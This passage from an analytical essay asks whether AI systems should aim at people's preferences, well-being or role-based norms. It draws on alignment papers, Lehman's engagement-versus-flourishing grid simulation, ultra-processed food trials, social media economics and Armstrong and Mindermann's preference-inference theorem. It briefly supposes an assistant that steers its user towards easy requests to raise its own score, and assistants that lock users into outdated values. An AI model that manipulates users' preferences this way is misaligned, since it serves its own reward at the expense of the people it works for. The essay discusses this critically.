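A developer could also test whether the order of reflection matters. Suppose 1,000 late-night viewers see their own sleep records and a short defence of idle pleasure, half in one order and half in the other. If 62% of one group and 60% of the other then ask for a lock, the order made little difference. If the figures are 75% and 45%, many of the answers depend on the order the developer chose, and the developer shouldn't present either figure as what viewers want on reflection. The gap between the two figures would be a crude measure of Yudkowsky's spread.

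This is far from ideal reflection, because participants would think for perhaps half an hour about a few facts that somebody else had picked. Sobel also notes the common complaint that nobody can know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Yudkowsky says that people helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a superintelligent AI would need different precautions. An app is much more like a helpful friend than a superintelligent AI. If Nadia has seen her sleep record, thought it over at breakfast and still wants no lock, the app's developer has no evidence about her reflective preferences that would justify installing one.

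## The case for aiming at well-being or norms instead of preferences

Suppose Nadia does refuse the lock. What she does, what she says and what she wants on reflection now agree, but she still sleeps only five hours a night. Someone who aims at well-being can say that her life is going worse than it could, whatever she prefers. Someone who aims at norms asks how a video app ought to treat a tired person at half past midnight. Perhaps it shouldn't start the next video automatically, and we can conclude that without a full theory of what is good for Nadia. Both positions use preferences as evidence but not as the goal.

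### Four assumptions about preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues identify four assumptions behind most work on alignment:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
3. A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
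4. A system that serves many people should do this for their combined preferences.

One objection to aligning AI to preferences is that people cannot rank every pair of options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference and still not be indifferent, since a small bonus on one side would not settle the choice. A record of her preferences would also leave out the reasons for them. If Nadia likes a documentary because it is true, she won't want an invented one that is equally gripping, but her ranking of the documentary alone wouldn't show this.

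The usual defence of the second assumption is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose it prefers A+ to A but cannot compare either with B. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. They also object, more basically, that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are worth having.

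Changing preferences are a problem for the third assumption. If Nadia's preferences change because she has learned something, a system can follow the better-informed ones. But they can also change through drift or an addictive environment, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. A system may even gain by causing the change. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points for satisfying an easy request and 6 for a hard one. If it maximises its total over a month, it has an incentive to talk its user into easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants that rank outcomes only within a fixed series of requests, so that they don't prefer one series over another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

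Against the fourth assumption, they point out that combining people's answers to different questions doesn't show what is good for everyone. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but we still wouldn't know whether they think it should reproduce them. A single system that optimised everyone's combined preferences would also give enormous power to whoever built it.

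### Norms for a role

One proposed alternative to following preferences is that each system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as an ideal assistant would, admitting uncertainty about what the user wants and leaving hard choices to her. It should also recognise that her values can outrank her latest request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It may refuse to harm other people.

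Aiming at norms departs less from current practice than it seems to. The people who rate chatbot answers mostly judge how well an answer follows instructions or how truthful it is, not what they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward models already learn approximate norms, although developers describe them as learning preferences. On this reading, a rater who rewards an answer just for being long has misapplied the norm of helpfulness, and a developer can correct for that without claiming to know the rater's true preferences.

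People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use norms people would hypothetically agree on, that people can run separate systems where these hardly affect anyone else, and that minimum standards are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome. The last reply is the most convincing, because people with very different ideas of a good evening can agree that an app shouldn't mislead Nadia about how long she has been watching. Hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because somebody has to decide how the imagined negotiators reason, and the ideal-adviser approach had the same difficulty.

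A fair negotiation may also produce bad norms. The essay *Position* (2026) argues that AI should be aligned to people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It also rejects preferences as the target, but objects that negotiators with bad values may endorse norms that reflect those values. It proposes a non-negotiable floor and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, since they favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, but the requirement of reasonableness is then largely a floor itself.

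Norms can be as hard to learn as preferences. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that language models tend to over-imitate, copying behaviour that isn't a norm. A model that saw every guest at a dinner looking at a phone might conclude that guests are supposed to do so. AI can also change the norms. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of widespread use making people more accepting of AI agency. A company could make constant interruptions normal and then truthfully say that its product follows the norm. Researchers also often leave the norms vague, according to a review of 281 papers in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026).

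### Lehman's simulated agent

The case for well-being starts from the gap between what attracts people and what meets their needs. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) illustrates this gap with a simple model in which an agent moves around a grid of 64 squares. The agent has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential). Some squares are sources that each satisfy one need. A source's salience (c in the earlier notation) is how strongly it attracts the agent, and its replenishment rate (b) is how quickly it satisfies the need.

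The agent attends to its lowest unmet need. It goes to the most salient source it remembers, or explores if it knows of none, and stays until the need is full or a lower one runs out. Each need has a level between 0 and 100 that drops by 1 point per step. A source adds 7 points times its replenishment rate.

In the first experiment, Lehman compared a supportive grid, where salience matched replenishment, with an adversarial one that also contained highly salient but slow sources of belonging. A normal source with a rate of 1 gives a net gain of 6 points per step, so it fills an empty need in about 17 steps. A source with a rate of 0.25 gives a net gain of 0.75 points per step and would take 133 steps. But a full need for food or safety runs out in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave the slow source before its need for belonging is full. Over 40 runs, the agent spent more time on sources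 in the adversarial grid and met fewer needs on average. The slower the added sources were, the larger the loss. In a log from a later experiment, where the slow source stood for social media, the agent repeated a cycle of 75 minutes of work, 280 of browsing and 75 of eating, and never got to esteem.

The second experiment tested whether such sources would appear without anyone designing them. Lehman began with extra sources of belonging that were as good as the ordinary ones. A search procedure then varied their salience, replenishment and number over many generations, keeping the grids that scored best. When the score was flourishing, measured by needs met, the search produced sources that were both attractive and satisfying, and engagement rose as a by-product. When the score was engagement, both measures rose at first, probably because the agent wasted less time wandering. Flourishing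 then fell as the search filled the grid with highly salient, poorly replenishing sources, which kept the agent busy for longer.

The early period is the most useful part of the result because a company that measured engagement and well-being then would see both rise, and might wrongly rely on that link later.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions, as Lehman acknowledges. The agent's behaviour is fixed, so unlike a quoll that learns to avoid toads, it never learns that a less salient source would satisfy it sooner. Unlike a subscriber who can cancel, it cannot leave the grid. Salience and replenishment can vary independently in the model, whereas in life the easiest way to attract people may be to give them something good. Flourishing is defined as meeting the needs the model specifies. The experiments therefore show that optimising engagement can produce supernormal stimuli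 under these conditions, but not how often those conditions hold for real products.

### Governing how preferences change

Lehman's agent keeps the same needs throughout, but people's wants change as they use a product. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes governing this change. It describes preferences as layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. All of these layers change over time, and the tools people use help form them. A system can therefore satisfy a preference that it helped create.

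Their proposed target is a person's true well-being over a whole period, which includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. The system can't observe this directly, so it has to estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should not strongly regret the result at the end.
- Her preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
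- Errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint shows how much depends on details. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between Nadia's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ_max is a limit on each step. Suppose Nadia's taste for short clips would stay at 4 out of 10 under the baseline, but a new feed raises it to 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 over four weeks. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which total 5. The feed meets a δ_max of 2 but exceeds a budget of 4. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump of 2 points in the last week would satisfy both conditions.

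If the baseline is the feed that got Nadia hooked, a feed that helped her cut down would count as an influence to be limited. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They leave open the baseline, the limits and which changes count as improvements. The regret test can't settle these questions, because a feed that taught Nadia to love short clips might leave her with no regrets. Their framework is valuable because it requires a designer to state these judgements openly, but the designer still has to make them.

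An assistant that tries to leave people as they are still influences them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model assistants that pull users towards a picture of their past values. Suppose the values that suit a person's circumstances move by 1 point a year, and each year she closes half the gap between those values and her own. Without an assistant, she settles into a lag of 2 points. Suppose an assistant then pulls her a fifth of the way back towards its picture of her each year, and closes only a tenth of the gap between that picture and her current values. Ignoring the model's random and social influences, her lag grows to 6 points. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. She may not notice it, because an assistant that resembles her will seem trustworthy even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues treat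 fitting in with circumstances as useful in their model, but acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

### Why more data may not help

Kanwal and Tran's system would have to estimate well-being from behaviour, feedback and language. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that observations of people are a poor foundation for alignment, and that collecting more of them leaves most of the faults in place, because a larger sample reduces only random sampling error. The people in the sample may differ from those the system will serve. Some don't answer, and those who do may tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option. The data may omit the real cause of a choice. People also react to the system, so its earlier answers affect their later judgements.

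They would rather align systems to stated principles, arguing that people are better at agreeing on rational rules than at following them. For example, most people accept that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments they often choose z over x. A system that copied their choices would copy this inconsistency. Rodemann and colleagues describe a method that prevents this by inferring the preference for x over z instead of asking about that pair. But if one of the first two answers was a mistake, the method carries it forward and never collects the answer that might have exposed it. A perfectly consistent chooser can also still fall for a supernormal stimulus, as the gull chick does.

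In their practical example, Rodemann and colleagues compare two ways of choosing each next word from the language model GPT2-XL. The first scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87 to 83), and the second scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety (90 to 82). Human judges found the second method's text more coherent in 66% of comparisons and more fluent in about 60%. So imitating what people write isn't the best way to produce what they like to read. But the test used people's judgements to decide which method was better, so it favours one kind of human evidence over another and doesn't show that a developer can do without human evidence altogether. They also present the opposing view that training on human feedback can improve performance on a well-defined task at lower cost.

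### Who defines well-being

Any principle about well-being depends on someone's decision about what well-being is. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that Buddhist traditions see flourishing as freedom from craving rather than an accumulation of good experiences, and that what helps a child flourish differs from what helps an adult. It concludes that well-being cannot be treated as fixed or universal. Anyone who builds a measure of well-being still has to choose what to count. The company Gloo directed the research behind *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), which offers a benchmark for how well models support flourishing and calls it a starting point. A developer who trained a model to score well on it would be adopting that team's choice.

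Disagreement about what makes a life good matters less for harms that nearly every account recognises. People who define a good life differently may still agree that chronic lack of sleep is bad for Nadia. The disagreement matters much more if a system has to decide whether she should spend her free hour on comedy, prayer or piano practice.

Operators can also game a measure of well-being. If an app's score depends on how rested its users say they feel, its operator can raise the score by asking on Sunday mornings. Lehman thinks such failures may be a fundamental limit of optimisation. As a partial remedy, he proposes replacing a single score with four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's account of love: care for a person's growth, readiness to respond to her, respect for her own aims, and deepening knowledge of her. He doesn't want machines to imitate affection. He also proposes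 using several versions of the system, and having a system act where different accounts of loving action agree.

Lehman tested part of this in the grid. An early OpenAI language model read logs of the agent's activities from 30 runs, 15 in each kind of grid, and correctly judged whether the agent was flourishing in all of them. Lehman also searched for grids that the model would rate well, and the agent met more of its needs in those than in either original grid, so a rough proxy helped. But a small grid offers few ways to get a good rating without helping the agent.

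The same approach failed when Lehman added users who flourished through heavy use of social media, perhaps because they had found a supportive group of artists there. The model relied on general assumptions about people and judged that these users were doing badly. When it could ask users about their experience, it told the two groups apart. But Lehman simulated these users too, using a language model that was told in its prompt whether social media was good for the person it was playing. Real users may not know whether social media is good for them, or may not want to say. Still, on the well-being view, a system should treat users' statements this way, as evidence that can overturn its first guess.

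It is also Lehman's main answer to the charge of paternalism. He counts autonomy as part of flourishing and wants users to be able to correct the system, opt out or choose a different one. But if autonomy is only one part of flourishing, a large enough gain in health could outweigh it and justify the lock that Nadia refused. Norms protect her better, because a rule against overriding a considered refusal still applies when the system predicts a benefit.

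Kanwal and Tran give a different reply: any system that structures people's interactions already influences what they want. This is persuasive about defaults, because somebody has to decide whether the next video starts by itself, and the setting that produces the most viewing is no more neutral than the one that lets people sleep. But it doesn't justify removing options. If autoplay is off, Nadia can continue with one tap, whereas a lock would stop her from watching.

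## When a human response to an exaggerated stimulus is a mistake

Whether Nadia's midnight scrolling is a mistake doesn't depend on how it affects her chances of having children. Fitness is enough to judge where a mayfly lays its eggs, but people want many other things, so using contraception need not be a mistake. A sad song may work partly by imitating a distressed voice, but a listener who cries at it hasn't made a mistake either.

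Sweeteners are a harder case because they match the gull chick's rod so closely. A diet drink supplies the cue, sweetness, without the sugar that sweetness used to signal. But the drinker usually knows this and buys the drink because she doesn't want the sugar. For people, then, we have to split the benefit b into what the cue signalled to our ancestors and what matters to the person now. A diet drink provides none of the first but may provide the second. Conversely, a taste for revenge may have protected our ancestors from cheats but can still ruin a person's life.

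Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, extend the idea of evolutionary traps to people and therefore consider well-being as well as fitness. They call this a pragmatic choice, because researchers still disagree about what fitness means for a species whose culture also evolves. They separate objective measures of well-being, such as access to sanitation and healthcare, from subjective ones, such as how content people say they are. However, well-being is much harder to agree on than a measure such as the number of nestlings that die.

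### Four marks of a mistake

One sign of a mistake is later regret, which comes from the person herself, often after the cue has gone. But regret also depends on what she has learned to feel guilty about. Oliveira, Bestetti and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning the validity of food addiction*, note that people with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder marked by severe food restriction, may see anything they eat as excessive. A starving person who regrets a sandwich was still right to eat it. Regret also doesn't reveal mistakes that nobody has noticed. A smoker in 1940 who had never heard that cigarettes cause lung cancer had no reason to regret smoking because of the cancer risk.

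A second sign is wanting something without liking it. The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at bitter things, so an experimenter can estimate liking from their faces. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward circuits of some rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube, but they reacted to the taste of sugar as before. Berridge and Terry Robinson later proposed that addictive drugs sensitise the wanting system, so an addict can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less.

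If wanting and liking are separable, a person can keep responding to a cue that brings no satisfaction, and a record of their choices will show only the wanting. Still, people can have good reasons to want things they don't enjoy. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby takes no pleasure in it and isn't mistaken. Enjoying something doesn't show that it was a sound choice either, because people can thoroughly enjoy things that are killing them.

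The ecologists' test relies on harm that researchers measure independently of the choice. It is the most convincing of the four tests when the harm is severe and brings little in return, but much less convincing when the person accepts the harm for the sake of something else. For example, mountaineers have a high death rate, but that doesn't mean a particular climber should have stayed at home.

The last sign of a mistake is that a person pays to restrict her own future choices, which suggests she probably does want them restricted. But people who don't foresee a temptation won't pay to avoid it, so those with the worst problem may be the least willing to pay for a remedy. And, as with the website blocker, payment doesn't settle which side of a conflict is right, since a person with anorexia might pay for a lock on her fridge.

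These marks can mislead for different reasons, so several of them are much stronger evidence of a mistake than one. Food is a good place to look for several at once, because researchers can control what people are offered and weigh what they leave.

### Eating more without liking it more

Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Some writers suggest that manufacturers engineer them to have supernormal appeal. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) mentions this idea and notes that no earlier randomised trial had tested whether such foods make people gain weight.

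Twenty adults lived for four weeks in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the meals, as served, for calories, calories per gram, protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre. They served about twice as much as each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

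People rated the two diets as similarly pleasant, though they should have liked the ultra-processed meals more if exaggerated flavour had caused the extra eating. The gap was 4.8 points on a 100-point scale and could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of hunger, fullness and satisfaction, adjusted for how much they had eaten, were also close.

The trial doesn't show that this is wanting without liking. It had only 20 people, so the true gap in pleasantness could plausibly have been as large as 11 points. It also didn't measure wanting separately from eating. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* describes one family of measures of palatability that includes both how pleasant people find a food and how much of it they eat. If palatability is measured by how much people eat, a food they eat more of is more palatable by definition, so its palatability can't explain why they ate more.

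Hall and colleagues suggested other reasons people may have eaten more on the ultra-processed diet. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because softer food is easier to chew and swallow, and may have taken in more before they felt full. The two diets also matched in calories per gram only when drinks were counted. The ultra-processed foods contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre in the drinks, which lowered the average calories per gram. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed ones.

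Protein might also have contributed, since it supplied 14% of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the unprocessed one. Someone who eats until she has had 350 kcal of protein will eat about 2,240 kcal of the unprocessed diet (350 / 0.156) and 2,500 kcal of the ultra-processed one (350 / 0.14). The difference of about 260 kcal is roughly half the gap that Hall and colleagues found, and they say protein could explain at most half.

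Each participant spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, and ate from a menu reserved for those days. On chamber days, people ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal). Either the meals or the setting removed the difference seen on other days, which counts against explaining that difference by processing alone.

### What the later trials separated

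*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses Hall's data to explain why people ate so few calories on the unprocessed diet. The analysis covers 1,680 meals and excludes snacks and drinks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but took in 330 kcal a day less. They left pasta, steak and cream on their plates and filled up on fruit and vegetables. Eating speed is a poor explanation for this, because slower eating should lead to smaller meals by weight.

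Brunstrom and colleagues think people were partly seeking vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed meals, these came mostly in bulky, low-calorie foods such as spinach and carrots, so getting enough of them left less room for higher-calorie food. In the ultra-processed meals, they came in high-calorie foods, some of them fortified. There, the richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes.

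The other factor they propose is the mix of carbohydrate and fat. They score it as

1 − |2x − 1|

where x is carbohydrate's share of the calories from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with an even mix scores 1, and one with 90% from carbohydrate scores 0.2. Meals with a more even mix tended to be larger in calories, and the ultra-processed lunches and dinners were more evenly mixed. In a statistical model, this score and the share of calories from low-calorie foods together accounted for 88% of the gap in calories. However, Brunstrom and colleagues calculated both from what people had eaten, so the model describes the larger meals without establishing what made them larger. They were also reusing data from a trial with a different purpose, and they call for new experiments.

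If the vitamin explanation is right, the ultra-processed diet is not much like a painted rod, because the pancakes did contain the vitamins people were seeking. The change was that people could get those vitamins without filling up on vegetables.

Other researchers have varied one feature at a time. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets, both about 95% ultra-processed and matched for how much people liked them. One diet used foods with textures that slow eating, and people ate 369 kcal a day less on it. Differences in liking did not explain the gap. The slower diet also offered less fat (22% of calories against 33%), but the researchers found no sign that this caused the difference.

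Kevin Hall described a further trial in an interview with Liebman for the magazine *Nutrition Action*. It compares four diets to separate the effect of calories per gram from that of "hyperpalatable" foods, which combine fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. The first half of the participants ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet high in both than on a minimally processed one. They did not overeat on an ultra-processed diet low in both. They still overate, though perhaps by less, when the diet had many calories per gram but few hyperpalatable foods. These interim results suggest that exaggerated flavour combinations increase overeating but aren't necessary for it.

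*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood (2025)* tested whether an ultra-processed diet changes what people eat afterwards. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81% ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food, each supplying only the calories they needed. After each diet, they ate freely from a buffet. Overall, the earlier diet made no difference to how much they ate or what they picked. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this comparison was exploratory and the group was already small, so the finding needs to be repeated.

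Hall's participants ate about 25 kcal less with each successive day on the ultra-processed diet, and some critics expected the gap between the diets to close in a longer study. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) had 55 overweight or obese hospital staff in England follow each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets met national healthy-eating guidelines. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They also reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet.

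This time people did prefer the taste of the ultra-processed food. Ten participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, and none did while on the ultra-processed one. The nutritionist Marion Nestle, in *Ultra-processed diets promote excess calorie consumption*, suggests that participants may have eaten less on both diets because they didn't much like the "healthy" meals. So how much people like their food may affect how much they eat at home, even though it didn't explain the result in Hall's ward.

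Trials find fairly consistently that some ultra-processed diets lead people to eat more, but researchers disagree about why. The University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* by Eric Robinson, Faidon Magkos and Ciarán Forde, who reviewed five trials and found only weak support for an effect of processing itself. They point instead to soft texture, calories per gram, saturated fat and salt, and too little fibre and protein. Dicken and colleagues think processing matters beyond nutritional quality, but calories per gram is one of the mechanisms they propose, so the two explanations overlap. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, wants to shift attention from tastiness to food's effects on metabolism.

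### Paying to use an app less

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people would limit their own phone use, in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one randomly chosen group to cut down on social media and similar apps for a few weeks. This group kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on their future use. Many used it without being paid to, and it cut the group's average use by about 22 minutes a day.

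The limits are more revealing, because Becker and Murphy's rational addict would not need them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model of habit and self-control to their results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate assumes that the plans people make in advance should count over their choices in the moment. Someone who thinks Nadia understands her evening better at midnight than at breakfast would interpret the same data differently. Even if advance plans are what should count, more than two thirds of use has some other cause.

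Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied one such cause in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). With real money at stake, they asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone's TikTok accounts deactivated, including their own, and $10 for Instagram. An economist who looked only at the first pair of figures would conclude that the apps are worth a good deal to their users.

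Many students therefore use a product they wish did not exist. The two answers for TikTok are $87 apart, and only what other people were doing changed between them. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations, but there is less to miss if everyone leaves. An evolved response to an exaggerated cue isn't needed to explain this, just as it isn't needed to explain why people stand up at a concert when the row in front stands.

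These students haven't necessarily made a mistake either. Given what the others do, staying may be each student's best option, and she may not regret it. A lock on her own phone would make her worse off. Revealed preference is misleading here because she was never offered the option she likes best, and a student with perfect self-control would make the same choices.

### Where the comparison is loose

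Critics of "food addiction" object that it renames things psychologists already understood. Researchers usually diagnose it with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the psychiatric criteria for drug dependence. Oliveira and colleagues report that in one nationally representative study, underweight people had more symptoms on a version of this scale than any other weight group. People with anorexia often meet the scale's criteria whether or not they binge. They feel out of control around food while eating very little, and it is hard to see how supernormal food could cause this.

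Oliveira and colleagues also cite a study in which people who expected pleasure from the food they craved had fewer symptoms of food addiction, while those who felt guilt and loss of control had more. Someone who follows Berridge could take this as a sign of wanting without liking, but Oliveira and colleagues take it as a sign that the scale measures distress about eating. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these interpretations because it measures how people feel about eating, not how hard they will work for food or how much they enjoy it. The critics' case against the concept of food addiction and its scale still leaves open whether some foods exploit an appetite in people who feel no distress.

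The looseness has practical consequences. Ludwig describes a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney filed in December 2025, accusing food companies of "hacking human biological instincts". But ultra-processed food is a very broad category. ABC News' *Is it the food or how it's processed?* (2026) lists whole-grain bread, yogurt, tofu and infant formula among foods that are highly processed but nutritious.

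Jørgensen and colleagues stretch the idea of a trap further. They identify 14 global traps, including climate change, nuclear weapons and misinformation. Each must have grown out of something adaptive, have a mechanism that makes it hard to escape, and either harm well-being or have "been hypothesized" to do so in future. They don't require that anyone prefer the worse option to a better one, and a study that left out preference would fail the first of Robertson and Hutto's tests. They present their list as a first step and invite scrutiny, but the list can't show that people respond to nuclear weapons the way mayflies respond to asphalt.

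"Supernormal stimulus" is an even narrower term than "trap", because it applies only when there is a natural stimulus for comparison. Ross-Smith could compare her rod with a model of a gull's head, but a video feed has no agreed natural counterpart.

### Which human cases would pass

A human version of the ecologists' three-part test would still require a choice between real alternatives, but would replace fitness with an independent measure of well-being. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) adds that animals in new conditions can also err by failing to use something good. People who avoid a useful vaccine might be making this mistake.

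Smoking easily qualifies as a mistake, because smokers choose cigarettes when they could do without them, the harm is severe, and many regret starting and pay for help to stop. But nicotine acts on the brain directly, so a cigarette may not be an exaggerated version of any natural cue.

On present evidence, choosing contraception, music or diet drinks isn't a mistake, because people who choose them don't generally do worse by a measure they would accept. The students' use of TikTok wasn't this kind of mistake either. They were kept on it by one another's choices, and most users would have paid to remove it, even though their behaviour seemed to favour it.

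For ultra-processed food, Hall's trial is less decisive than it looks because people received one diet at a time. How much they ate of each diet reveals little about which they would have chosen. Dicken's trial gives better evidence of preference. Participants preferred the taste of the ultra-processed diet, on which they lost less weight, and only the other diet made anyone drop out. However, the difference in weight was about one kilogram, and "bad" LDL cholesterol fell further on the ultra-processed diet. A proper test would offer both diets side by side for months, at the same price and with the same effort, and compare the health of people who chose differently with that of people assigned to each diet at random.

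The claim that late-night scrolling is generally a mistake remains unproven. The limits people set in *Digital Addiction* show that many want to use their phones less, but not that their phone use harms them. The evidence is stronger in Nadia's case, because she regrets the scrolling and loses sleep to it. Settling the question would still require comparing her life with the feed to her life without it, and her viewing record covers only her life with it.

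## Whether behaviour alone can separate mistakes from preferences

Suppose an algorithm records where flies choose to lay their eggs. A pale pond polarises 40% of the light it reflects, and 60 eggs in 100 survive there. A darker pond polarises 75%, and 70 survive. A dark road polarises 97%, and none survive. The flies prefer the road, then the darker pond, then the pale one, much as the flies that Robertson and colleagues trapped preferred the darker trays.

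The flies may value polarised light and choose well, or they may value surviving eggs but choose badly because they judge how safe a surface is by how strongly it polarises light. Both explanations predict the order in the algorithm's data, and both predict that the flies would like a glass building at 99% even more. If the algorithm starts out treating the two explanations as equally likely, it will still do so after a million flies, because every choice is equally probable under both.

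Either explanation can be used to predict the flies' behaviour. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, makes the same point about two physical theories with identical predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, and in practice that doesn't matter. But which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the flies. If the first is right, they would benefit from more roads, and if the second is right, somebody should cover the roads.

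Testing more surfaces helps up to a point. If the flies could choose only between the two ponds, their choices wouldn't show whether they follow polarisation or egg survival, since the dark pond is better on both. Adding the road shows that they follow polarisation. But a fly could follow polarisation for its own sake or as a sign of water, and we won't learn which by testing more surfaces. To call the road a mistake, biologists rely on egg survival, a standard they get from evolutionary theory.

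### Goals and planners

The same problem arises for any agent that might make mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. They describe a person by a goal and a way of choosing. The goal is a reward function, R, which rates every action in every situation. The way of choosing is a "planner", p, which contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the goal gives a policy, π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

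p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, they pick the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Nadia's late-night scrolling therefore fits a goal of watching videos, getting more sleep or learning Portuguese, as long as we can choose the planner to match.

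This problem is worse than the one with the commuter who walks home by the river. There we assumed that she chose well, so watching her on other routes could show whether she likes the water or dislikes the traffic. If we don't know how well she chooses, we can't tell which is true, however many routes we watch her take.

The theorem still applies if we ask her, because speech is behaviour too, and a complete policy includes what she would say to an interviewer. Her answer is good evidence only if we assume that she usually understands her own wishes and reports them honestly. That assumption is reasonable, but her answers alone cannot establish it.

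A cautious system might try to do fairly well whatever the person's goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits this strategy. Suppose the furthest any policy could fall short of the best achievable score, under any goal, is 20 points. Then whatever the system does, it falls at least 10 points short under some goal. This is a worst case, and that goal may be a very odd one, but behaviour alone gives the system no reason to think so.

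### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a goal and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. Three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest that fit:

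| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters: every action scores 0 | Does what Nadia does, whatever the goal |
| Score 1 for doing what Nadia does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate score |
| Score −1 for doing what Nadia does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score |

Three hypothetical versions of Nadia behave exactly as the real Nadia does. The first wants nothing, the second is perfectly rational at every moment, and the third gets everything wrong.

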